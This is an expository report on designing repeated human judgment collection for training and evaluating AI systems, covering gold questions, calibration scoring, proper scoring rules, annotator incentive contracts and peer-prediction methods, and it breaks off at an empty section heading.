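# Designing repeated human judgment collection for training and evaluating AI systems

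## What repeated judgments are, what AI developers use them for, and how they are scored

Annotation, or labelling, means attaching human judgments to items so that developers can use them to train or test AI systems. An item may be a photograph, a sentence or a pair of chatbot replies, and the judgment may be a category, a rating, a choice or a probability. Most large collections take place online, where one participant often gives dozens or hundreds of judgments of the same form. The organiser affects these judgments by deciding what participants learn about their earlier answers, what they are paid for and which items they see in which order.

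*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes contests on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Participants looked at white blood cells and judged whether each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. After eight practice images, they worked through the contest images with no time limit. Some answered yes or no, and others set a slider to the likelihood of a blast. Participants had to complete at least 200 images to qualify for the leaderboard. The organisers already knew the answers for about one image in three. Participants saw the correct answer after each of these images but got no feedback on the others. Only the images with known answers counted towards the prizes, which ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for twelfth.

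Gold questions are items whose answers the organiser already knows. The organiser mixes them in with the other items to check participants' work, teach them or decide their pay. Some organisers also use gold questions as an entrance test. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, recommends that annotators pass a set of them before starting work.

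A session with chatbot replies looks similar on the screen. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people recruited through the research platform Prolific spent about half an hour comparing pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The organiser has no answer key for these comparisons, which makes gold questions harder to write. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for them. The answer must be close to certain, because when a pair splits people evenly, the organiser can't tell a careful choice from a random one. The question must also look like the ordinary ones, or participants may recognise it and answer only that one carefully.

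To find candidate gold questions, Liu and colleagues ran an existing preference-predicting model over the data and kept the pairs it predicted with the highest confidence. On most of six datasets, the model's prediction matched the human choice for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. In a trial with 90 annotators, they compared these questions with plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones more sharply than mistakes on the instructions did. "Gold" here means a choice that nearly everyone would make, which is enough to catch carelessness but gives the organiser little reason to tell a careful annotator who disagrees that they are wrong.

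### Three ways to repeat a judgment

Most repeated judgments are of new items of the same kind. A participant's judgments of two hundred different cells show how often they are right, whether they lean towards "yes", and whether either changes during the session. Such estimates need many judgments. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), estimating the gap between one person's stated confidence and their accuracy often takes 100 or more.

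Showing the same item again later measures consistency. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why a single pass cannot do this. They treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's stable tendency + situational noise

With only one answer from each person, mistakes caused by situational noise look the same as mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge. Repeated judgments help distinguish them. If an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, the item and the person are the same, so the change comes from situational noise such as tiredness or distraction. If another annotator twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, the consistent error points to a lack of medical knowledge.

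Adding repeats takes little extra work. In the cell experiment of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 40 of the last 180 images were second showings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Such agreement rates are harder to interpret because people who remember their earlier answer may simply repeat it.

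An organiser can also ask for a second answer to the same item after more thinking time. Comparing the quick and slow answers shows how deliberation changes them, including when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Experiments that vary time without asking twice provide only part of this information. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had participants answer questions about 240 pictures each, some shown for 80 milliseconds and some for as long as the participant liked. Free viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, but this average difference between viewing conditions doesn't show whose answers changed or in which direction.

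### What developers do with the answers

The oldest use of repeated judgments is to make training labels. Epping and colleagues combined nine judgments per image into one crowd label and trained an image classifier on those labels. A classifier learns the patterns in its labels, so it can also learn a habit that many annotators share, such as missing rare cases.

Preference data serve a different purpose. Developers use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. The usual assumption links scores to choices by a simple formula:

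probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons of this kind from over 6,400 annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They note that automatic checks can replace people where an answer is verifiable, as in mathematics, but cannot determine whether a story is engaging.

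Developers also need human answers for evaluation. A human baseline is the score people get on the same test as the model, and it depends heavily on who the people are and how they worked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses skilled professionals, who made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Both approaches are reasonable, but they define "human level" differently.

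The conditions under which people answer matter as much. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduce visual question-answering tests. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. In their own data, 13 of 20 models beat people who had glimpsed the picture, but only 6 beat people who had read the question first and looked for as long as they wished.

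When several answers may be equally good, the reference can be the spread of raters' opinions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended prompts, enough to show whether raters disagreed about a reply with a middling average rating.

### How labelling differs from a survey

On screen, a labelling task looks almost the same as a web survey, with a prompt, a few answer options and a button for the next page. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) draws on this similarity to apply decades of survey research to training data. Survey respondents take shortcuts when they are tired or bored, such as choosing the first acceptable option, and annotators have the same reasons to do so.

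Labelling tasks differ from surveys in ways that matter when designing long sessions. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and ends when the questions run out. A labelling task presents many similar items, usually about something other than the annotator, and often continues until the annotator chooses to stop. Because the items are similar, each judgment can influence the next. Because annotators can leave when they choose, the late judgments come only from those who stayed. If pooled accuracy rises over a session, the annotators may have learned, or the less accurate ones may have left. Distinguishing between these explanations requires records that track each person.

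Surveys also differ from labeling in their aims. A survey estimates a share of a population, such as the proportion of adults without health insurance, so its sample needs to mirror that population. Developers collect labels so that a model can learn a pattern and apply it to new cases. They therefore often include a higher proportion of rare cases than occurs in real life, and they have to choose how common positive cases are in a session.

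### Scoring probabilities

A participant's probability estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a participant is well calibrated, 80% of the cells they give an 80% chance of being a blast are blasts. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate blasts from other cells, regardless of the specific probabilities stated.

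The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, over all judgments, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the cell was a blast, 0 if it was not). Lower scores are better. Because the differences are squared, a confident mistake raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

Suppose a participant judges ten cells, of which five are blasts, and uses only two probabilities:

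| Stated probability | Judgments | Blasts among them | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |

At 90%, each of the four blasts adds 0.01 and each of the two other cells adds 0.81, for a subtotal of 1.66. At 20%, each of the three cells that are not blasts adds 0.04 and the one blast adds 0.64, for a subtotal of 0.76. The total is 2.42 across ten cells, so the Brier score is 0.242.

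Someone who answers 50% every time pays 0.25 on every cell and scores 0.25. The participant in the table put seven of ten cells on the right side of 50% and still barely did better. To see why, one can split the score into three parts, following a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed share, with each row weighted by its number of judgments. Here it is 0.6 × 0.233² + 0.4 × 0.05², or 0.034. Researchers often call this part "reliability", confusingly, since a low value is the good one.
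- Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed shares and the overall share of blasts, with the same weights: 0.6 × 0.167² + 0.4 × 0.25², or 0.042. It measures discrimination, and higher is better.
- Outcome uncertainty is the overall share of blasts times the share of other cells, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends on the items alone.

The sum is 0.034 − 0.042 + 0.250 = 0.242. The person who always says 50% has no calibration error, because half the cells were blasts, but also no resolution, because their answers don't help the organiser distinguish blasts from other cells. The other participant has useful knowledge, but overconfidence cancels most of its benefit to their score. If they had said 67% and 25% instead of 90% and 20%, their score would have been 0.208.

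Real novices can do worse than this. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, three groups of 100 online participants initially classified about 70% of cells correctly, with calibration errors of 0.062 to 0.067 and resolution of 0.047 to 0.059. Because half the cells were blasts, those averages imply Brier scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.27, no better than answering 50% for every cell. The sum only approximates the Brier score here because the analysis grouped nearby probabilities into bins, whereas the ten-cell example has one exact value per row.

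A calibration curve shows the same information graphically by plotting the average stated probability in each bin against the observed share, so perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. The example has two points, one well below the diagonal and one slightly above it. Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number, the weighted average of the unsquared gaps, which here is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16.

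The calibration curve and the calibration error both depend on how the judgments are binned. Epping and colleagues used seven bins to draw their curves and ten to compute the error. When a bin holds few judgments, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, so a small sample tends to make a participant look worse calibrated than they are.

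### Scoring yes-or-no answers

When participants answer only yes or no, researchers start from two rates. The hit rate is the share of blasts that the participant calls blasts, and one minus the hit rate is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of other cells that the participant calls blasts. If the participant above says "yes" wherever they had said 90%, they call four of the five blasts and two of the five other cells blasts, so their hit rate is 0.8 and their false-alarm rate is 0.4.

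Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, turns these rates into a measure of ability and a measure of leaning. It assumes that each cell produces some amount of evidence in the viewer's mind, that the amounts for blasts and for other cells follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the viewer says "yes" above some threshold. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

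sensitivity (d-prime) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the curves. For rates of 0.8 and 0.4 it is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. The criterion is −0.29, and the minus sign indicates a readiness to say "yes". A more cautious participant who catches three of five blasts and wrongly flags one of the other five has the same sensitivity and a criterion of +0.29. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before the calculation.)

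Both participants are right on 70% of cells. If only one cell in ten were a blast and their rates stayed the same, the cautious participant would be right 78% of the time and the other 62%, even though the cautious one would miss twice as many blasts. The share of correct answers can therefore be higher for the worse screener when positive cases are rare.

### Questions with and without a checkable answer

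All of these scores need an outcome. Pathologists can establish whether a cell is a blast, but no equivalent authority can establish which of two replies is better. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) distinguishes objective tasks, where the goal is to find the true label, from subjective tasks, where the goal is to capture what people think. Disagreement points to error in an objective task but is part of the result in a subjective one.

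Chew and colleagues represent the difference by giving each annotator their own true judgment of each item, which combines a shared part with a stable personal deviation. One annotator may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another may never find it so, without either making a mistake. Standard data cleaning can remove these stable differences. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed best for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart, which partly explains their very high agreement statistics.

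Some tasks fall between the two kinds. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and had reviewed the answers two months later. With the consensus label taken as correct, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in their model). Almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items) when each annotator's own later verdict was taken as correct instead. Four people are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the reversal is large, and it came from changing what counted as correct while the labels stayed the same.

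This difference affects what feedback the organiser can give participants. After a cell image, the organiser can show the correct answer and, after enough images, a calibration curve. After a pair of chatbot replies, the organiser can report only how other people chose or what the participant chose last time.

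## Paying for honest and careful judgments: the theory and its tests

Payment also depends on whether the organiser knows the correct answers. An organiser who knows which cells are blasts can pay for accuracy, but one who collects choices between chatbot replies has to pay for something else, such as passing a hidden check, giving the same answer twice or agreeing with other people. In either case, participants should report what they believe and look carefully enough for that belief to be useful. Economists have a good theory of how to pay for honesty, but paying for care is harder.

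### The quadratic rule

Suppose a participant believes that a cell is a blast with probability p and reports the probability r. The organiser starts from a fixed amount and deducts the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the cell is a blast and r² if it isn't. On average, the participant expects to lose

expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which equals

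expected loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report has no effect on p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the participant is. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive for every other report, so honest reporting minimises the expected loss. Payment rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. The squared error is also the Brier score for a single judgment, so an organiser who already computes Brier scores can base payments on them.

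Other penalties that look just as fair lack this property. For example, if the organiser deducts the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a participant with a belief of 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Anyone who works this out will always report 0 or 1.

The formula also shows that the quadratic rule barely penalizes small departures from honesty. Shading a report by 10 points costs a participant only 0.1², or 0.01, of the maximum payment. The rule therefore works only if participants have no other reason to shade their reports.

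### Paying with a chance of a prize

Risk aversion is one such reason. With a belief of 0.7, an honest participant loses either 0.09 or 0.49, an average of 0.21, while someone who reports 0.5 loses 0.25 whatever happens. A person who dislikes uncertain pay may accept the slightly higher average loss to avoid the gamble.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this problem by fixing the prize and making the chance of winning it depend on accuracy. Once the answer is known, the organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore one minus the squared error. Because there are only two possible payments, attitudes to risk no longer matter, and anyone who would rather win than lose has the best chance of winning if they report honestly.

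For a participant who is 70% sure that a cell is a blast, the chances are:

| Report | Chance of winning if it is a blast | Chance of winning if it is not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honesty is optimal, but a participant who never looks at the cell and always reports 50% still wins three times out of four. Looking carefully enough to become 70% sure raises the chance of winning by only four percentage points. With an $8 prize, that increase is worth 32 cents. With a prize of 10 cents per image, which is closer to what a large labelling project could afford, it is worth 0.4 cents. If the careful look takes ten seconds, the participant earns $1.44 an hour for the extra effort.

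The gain over a constant 50% is (p − 0.5)², which is 16 points for someone who becomes 90% sure. The rule therefore pays reasonably well for care on items that become clear after careful inspection, and very little on items that stay difficult. Overconfidence can eliminate the gain. The novices in the earlier cell experiment would have won only about 73% to 75% of the time under this rule.

### Why prizes by rank encourage exaggeration

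Many contests, including those on DiagnosUs, give prizes to the people at the top of a leaderboard. If the leaderboard uses Brier scores, honest reporting produces the best score on average. But winning a prize takes an exceptionally good score, and exaggeration makes both very good and very bad scores more likely.

Suppose a participant is 70% sure about each of ten unrelated cells, and winning takes an average Brier score of 0.10 or lower. If they report 70% each time, each cell they get right scores 0.09 and each one they get wrong scores 0.49, so they win only if they get all ten right, which has a 2.8% chance. If they report 100% each time, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so they can get one wrong and still win. This raises their chance of winning to 14.9%, about five times higher, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. A bonus for everyone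 who reaches a fixed score creates the same incentive to overstate confidence.

Over hundreds of cells luck averages out, and exaggerating this much would usually lose. Small distortions can still improve a contestant's chance of winning when contestants are closely matched. For example, twenty people might judge the same 200 cells and be 70% sure of each. If nineteen report 70% and one reports 72%, the one reporting 72% wins whenever at least 143 of the group's 200 favored answers are correct, which happens about 35% of the time. If all twenty reported 70%, they would tie, and each would have a one-in-twenty share of the win.

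An organiser can keep a single prize and restore honesty by drawing the winner at random, with chances that depend on the scores. With n participants and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each participant's chance is

chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

These chances add up to one, and each rises linearly with the participant's own score, so a better expected score always means a better chance. But even a perfect participant gets at most twice the average chance, which makes the contest less exciting and gives skilled people less reason to enter.

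### Does explaining the rule help?

The theory assumes that participants understand their incentives or at least trust the organiser's description of them. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested what happens when people see the binarized rule in detail. Researchers usually can't tell whether someone has reported a belief honestly, because they don't know the belief. Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants the probability they would be asked to report. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, with a stated chance of, say, eight in ten that it would be red. Participants then reported how likely the red urn was, for a chance to win $8. An honest report repeated the number on the screen.

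About 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version, over ten rounds. All of them read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned about the payment:

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
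| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the prize draw in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the chances of winning roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports were shifted towards 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports from people who saw the chances of winning were shifted this way, compared with 5.8% from people who saw no details.

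The payoffs can make a false report look attractive. Suppose a participant knows that red has an 80% chance but reports 70%. Their chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that blue is much less likely. One participant stayed at 50% because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". With the calculator, false reports no longer tended towards 50%, though many remained. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

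In another version, participants began with no details but saw their chances of winning after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In long labelling sessions, leaving the odds out of the instructions therefore won't help for long if participants can work them out from their payments.

The later guesses in each round are closer to labelling tasks, which don't show the correct probability on the screen. Participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to revise their estimates. When people saw the odds, 33% of reports were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 25% to 28% in most other versions. This effect is smaller, but reports were still clearly pulled towards the middle. Where the evidence pointed moderately to one urn, 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% when people saw the odds, compared with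 2.9% when they saw no details.

Danz and colleagues also ran a test that did not ask about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice between pairs of lottery tickets with the same payoffs as the binarized rule. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and tended instead to pick tickets with more equal chances. The payoffs themselves therefore seem to lead people toward the middle, however the question is worded.

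This bias can hide real differences. When Danz and colleagues repeated an older study of competition, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 points higher than women who performed equally well. Among participants who saw the odds, the gap was 4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a labelling project, the same pull towards 50% could make overconfident participants look well calibrated.

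### Replies and online tests

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the systematic biases. A reanalysis can rule out mistakes in the statistics, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

Healy and Kagel collected new data and found much less of a problem. On easy questions, very few participants misreported under either the binarized rule or a price list, in which people make a series of choices between betting on the event and betting on a lottery with known odds. On hard questions, Healy and Kagel attribute misreporting to confusion and mistakes, and they found little sign of deliberate manipulation in participants' chat messages. Most people told the truth even under a payment rule that did not reward it. When Healy and Kagel repeated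 the original experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen. The distortion that Danz and colleagues found is therefore probably not a fixed property of the rule, so an organiser can't assume it will be 20 points, or zero, in a new interface.

*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared paying online participants a flat fee with paying them under the binarized rule or a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. That mechanism randomly draws a chance of winning. If the chance is higher than the participant's reported probability, the participant plays a lottery with that chance. Otherwise, they win if the event happens. For probabilities that participants could work out from the information given, average accuracy was the same under all three methods, and the flat fee took the least time. Paying for accuracy did help less-educated participants.

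*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) reports results less favourable to payment. The binarized rule produced larger errors than asking people for their estimate without paying for accuracy. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both took more time and effort. Participants with better probability skills did better under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

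All of these tests used short sessions and beliefs that participants could mostly work out from the instructions, so they provide little evidence on whether payment keeps someone attentive on the three-hundredth cell image. But they make it hard to justify a screen that updates the odds as participants move a slider. It seems safer to tell participants truthfully that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, describe the draw in words, and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. In the version of the Pittsburgh experiment without details, one of 60 participants asked for the formula. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this solution, since incentives are supposed to work because people understand them.

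They suggest asking coarser questions with simpler rewards, such as paying people when the answer they consider most likely turns out to be correct. Shah and Zhou's "double or nothing" scheme (2016) does something similar with gold questions. The participant's payment grows by a fixed factor for each correct gold answer, stays the same for each one they skip and drops to zero if they get any wrong. With a factor of 1.25, answering raises the expected payment only if the participant is more than 80% sure, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The organiser learns which answers people are confident in without asking for a probability, but it is harsh to withhold a whole afternoon's pay over one mistake.

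### A contract for preference data

Preference data have no outcome to score. Liu and colleagues start from the company's lack of information about effort. They treat payment as a principal-agent problem, in which one party hires another but can't observe how hard they work. The annotator chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, the annotator reads each pair carefully with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin:

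probability of choosing A = θ × (share of careful people who prefer A) + (1 − θ) × ½

In another version, θ multiplies the difference in scores in the usual preference formula:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(score of A − score of B))

If A scores three points higher than B, a fully careful annotator chooses A 95% of the time, one who makes half the effort 82%, and one who makes no effort 50%.

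The company announces a base payment and a bonus. It then finds the value of θ that best explains the annotator's answers to n gold questions, and pays the bonus if this estimate is above a pass mark. The annotator chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of working. Liu and colleagues ask how close the company can get to the result it would achieve if it could see θ directly.

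If effort were fixed, more gold questions would help very quickly. The chance that a careful annotator fails through bad luck would fall exponentially with n. But annotators can respond to the test. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so an annotator can stay closer to the pass mark without much risk. They reduce their effort until the next small saving is no longer worth the extra risk of losing the bonus. In the model, the margin they leave shrinks roughly in line with √(log n / n), and their chance of failing shrinks in line with

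1 / √(n log n)

The company's shortfall from the ideal result shrinks at least this fast, and Liu and colleagues show that in some cases it shrinks no faster. Going from 10 gold questions to 100 divides this expression by about 4.5.

A company could instead pay a small amount for each correct gold answer. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many gold questions reduce it tenfold. In a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that no other form of contract can improve on this rate. But according to Liu and colleagues, the pass mark gives the company clearer control over the effort that annotators choose.

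These results describe how the shortfall changes as n grows, but the constants depend on things a company rarely knows, such as how much annotators dislike the work, so a company can't use the results to decide how many gold questions to include. Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred. With only a few gold questions, annotators who compare notes can identify them and answer just those carefully.

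The model also shows why test items must have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. Otherwise, the test would not measure the effort annotators put into the rest of the work.

### What the Prolific trial found

Liu and colleagues compared realistic and instructed gold questions by asking each participant on Prolific to choose the safer reply in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Each type of gold question went to 45 participants. The instructed version used the same two pairs as the realistic one but added a line stating which reply to select.

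| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, after passing both | Accuracy after failing at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The evidence for the advantage of realistic questions is weak. With seven ordinary pairs per person, one mistake lowers a person's accuracy by 14 points. The 4-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a question per person.

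The result may also have less to do with effort than the theory suggests. An annotator who misjudges which of two replies is safer will tend to misjudge other pairs too, however hard they try. Realistic gold questions therefore measure both ability and attention, while an instruction to select Response 1 tests only whether the annotator is reading. Measuring both is useful for choosing annotators but less useful for deciding who has earned a bonus.

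Everyone in the trial could earn the bonus, so we can't tell from it whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers, because Liu and colleagues needed a standard for accuracy. The trial therefore didn't test how well gold questions predict someone's care on closely matched pairs, where developers most need human judgment.

### Checking annotators against themselves

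Companies often check annotators by having an expert judge a sample of the same pairs and comparing the answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* explains why this works poorly for preferences. The expert has preferences too, so disagreement doesn't show that the annotator was careless. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer reply A. A careful annotator and a careful expert then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes well over a hundred checks per annotator.

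The companion paper proposes comparing annotators with themselves. In the simplest form of this self-consistency check, the organiser shows a pair again later and records whether the choice is the same. Suppose that careful people have stable preferences and that the annotator reads carefully with probability θ each time. If they read carefully both times, their answers match. Otherwise, the answers match half the time by chance. This gives

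probability of matching answers = (1 + θ²) / 2

A fully careful annotator matches every time, one who makes half the effort matches 62.5% of the time, and one who only flips coins matches 50% of the time. Real preferences are less stable, but even if careful annotators matched only 80% of the time, the gap between them and coin-flippers would be 30 percentage points, compared with 8 in the expert check.

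*How Humans Help LLMs* expresses this advantage as Fisher information, a measure of how much each check reveals about effort. Its formulas for the company's shortfall multiply Fisher information by the number of checks, so a check that reveals four times as much is worth four ordinary checks.

However, consistency is easy to fake. A participant who always chooses the reply on the left will give consistent answers unless the organiser swaps the positions, and one who always chooses the longer reply will do so even then. If the organiser pays for consistency, participants also have a reason to write down their answers or adopt a simple rule. Self-consistency checks are good at catching random clicking, and they work best when participants aren't paid directly for being consistent.

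### Paying by comparison with other people

An organiser without an answer key can also compare participants with one another. The simplest method pays two people when they give the same answer, so someone who prefers reply B but expects most people to prefer A will earn more by choosing A. Minority opinions then disappear from the data, even though the organiser may have wanted to collect them. Participants can also earn the full amount by always choosing the first reply, if everyone else does too.

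Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) dealt with the second problem by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. Their method rewards two people for agreeing on an item they both judged, then deducts the rate at which one person's answer on one item matches the other's answer on a different item. If both always choose the first reply, their answers match 100% of the time on both shared and different items, so they earn nothing. If they read carefully, agree on 80% of shared items and match 50% of the time across different items, they earn 0.3 per item.

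The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is designed to protect minority opinions. Each participant gives an answer and also predicts how many other people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log (actual share who gave it / average share that people predicted)

Suppose participants predict on average that 30% will prefer reply B, but 40% do. B is then surprisingly common, and everyone who chose it scores log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. Those who chose A score log(0.6/0.7), or about −0.15, even though A is the majority choice. (Prelec's average is a geometric mean, and participants also earn points for accurate predictions.)

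The method encourages honesty because people use their own opinions as evidence about others. Someone who prefers B has one more reason than an A supporter to think that B is popular. They should therefore expect the average prediction of B's popularity to be too low, because it includes the predictions of A supporters. If everyone else is honest, they do best by reporting B.

This reasoning holds only if a large group of people start from similar assumptions and update them sensibly. Participants must also believe the organiser's claim that honesty pays, since hardly anyone could check it. The Pittsburgh results suggest that explaining the formula might not reassure them.

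Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021, is easier to explain. It rewards forecasters for predicting the estimates of another group of capable forecasters. It suits questions that won't have an answer for decades, because a participant who expects the other group to think carefully has a reason to do so too. But participants earn more by ignoring anything they know that the other group doesn't. When the method is used for preference data, participants predict which reply most people will choose. These predictions can be useful, but they don't reveal which reply the participants themselves prefer.

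All these methods reward people for noticing whatever others notice, and the easiest thing to notice may have little to do with quality. If annotators know that others tend to favour longer replies, they can compare lengths instead of reading. They will then agree with one another more often than careful readers would, and no comparison between them can reveal the shortcut. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that organisers should therefore rely on occasional checks by someone trustworthy. For preference data, that means going back to gold questions, whose answers almost all careful people accept. Comparisons between participants are a weak basis for pay, but they can still help organisers find unusual patterns.

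### When payment weakens motivation

The theory so far assumes that work is a burden and that money compensates people for it. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues object in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025) that payment can reduce the interest people already have in a task. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who enjoyed drawing. Some children drew for a promised reward, some received an unexpected reward and some received none. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had expected one spent less time drawing than the others. Observers had also rated the drawings these children made for the reward as slightly worse.

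One explanation for why rewards can reduce interest in an activity is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who has drawn for a reward concludes that the reward was their reason for drawing. Another is that rewards make an activity feel controlled by someone else. Santy and colleagues argue that data platforms can enter a cycle in which interest falls, organisers add bonuses and checks to compensate, and participants then look for the quickest way to qualify.

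This may apply less to labelling, because the children already liked drawing, whereas few people would compare chatbot replies for half an hour without pay. Payment can't reduce people's interest much if they have little to begin with. Santy and colleagues also cite research linking higher pay to greater effort, and they accept that small incentives can get people started. The objection is stronger for volunteers, and for medical students who label images partly to learn. If an organiser gives such people bonuses and later withdraws them, they may put in less effort than they did before the bonuses.

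Their concern about shortcuts applies more widely, because participants now use chatbots to do paid tasks faster. Gold questions offer little protection, because pairs that are easy for a preference-predicting model are likely to be easy for a chatbot too. Someone who pastes every pair into a chatbot would probably pass the test and collect the bonus.

Researchers often give little thought to these choices. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance. Of these, 47 described both a base payment and a bonus, and 41 described only a base payment. Most researchers set the amount by rule of thumb and gave no reason, although a few referred to a minimum wage or the platform's recommendations.

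Kaur and colleagues recommend deciding which behaviour a study needs before deciding what to pay for. In a study of whether people rely too much on AI advice, for example, a bonus for correct answers gives participants an incentive they might not have at work to check the advice. The bonus may improve the data but also change the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe. Kaur and colleagues also provide a template for reporting the payment scheme and the reasons behind it.

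## Experiments on telling people how well they did

Giving participants feedback through gold questions could change their later judgments in three ways. Participants might learn to tell blasts from other cells more accurately. They might only shift their response criterion, saying "yes" more or less readily. Or they might change only how they use the confidence scale, for example by saying 70% where they used to say 90%.

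Some of these changes are more useful to the organiser than others. If participants state probabilities, the organiser can use the gold questions to correct an inflated scale afterwards, or choose a different cut-off between "yes" and "no", but no correction can add knowledge that the answers don't contain.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) also distinguishes several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback tells a person whether a particular answer was right. Performance feedback describes the person's judgments in general, and calibration feedback is one form of it. Environmental feedback describes the task itself, for example by telling a doctor that pneumonia often comes with a high fever.

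### Three training studies

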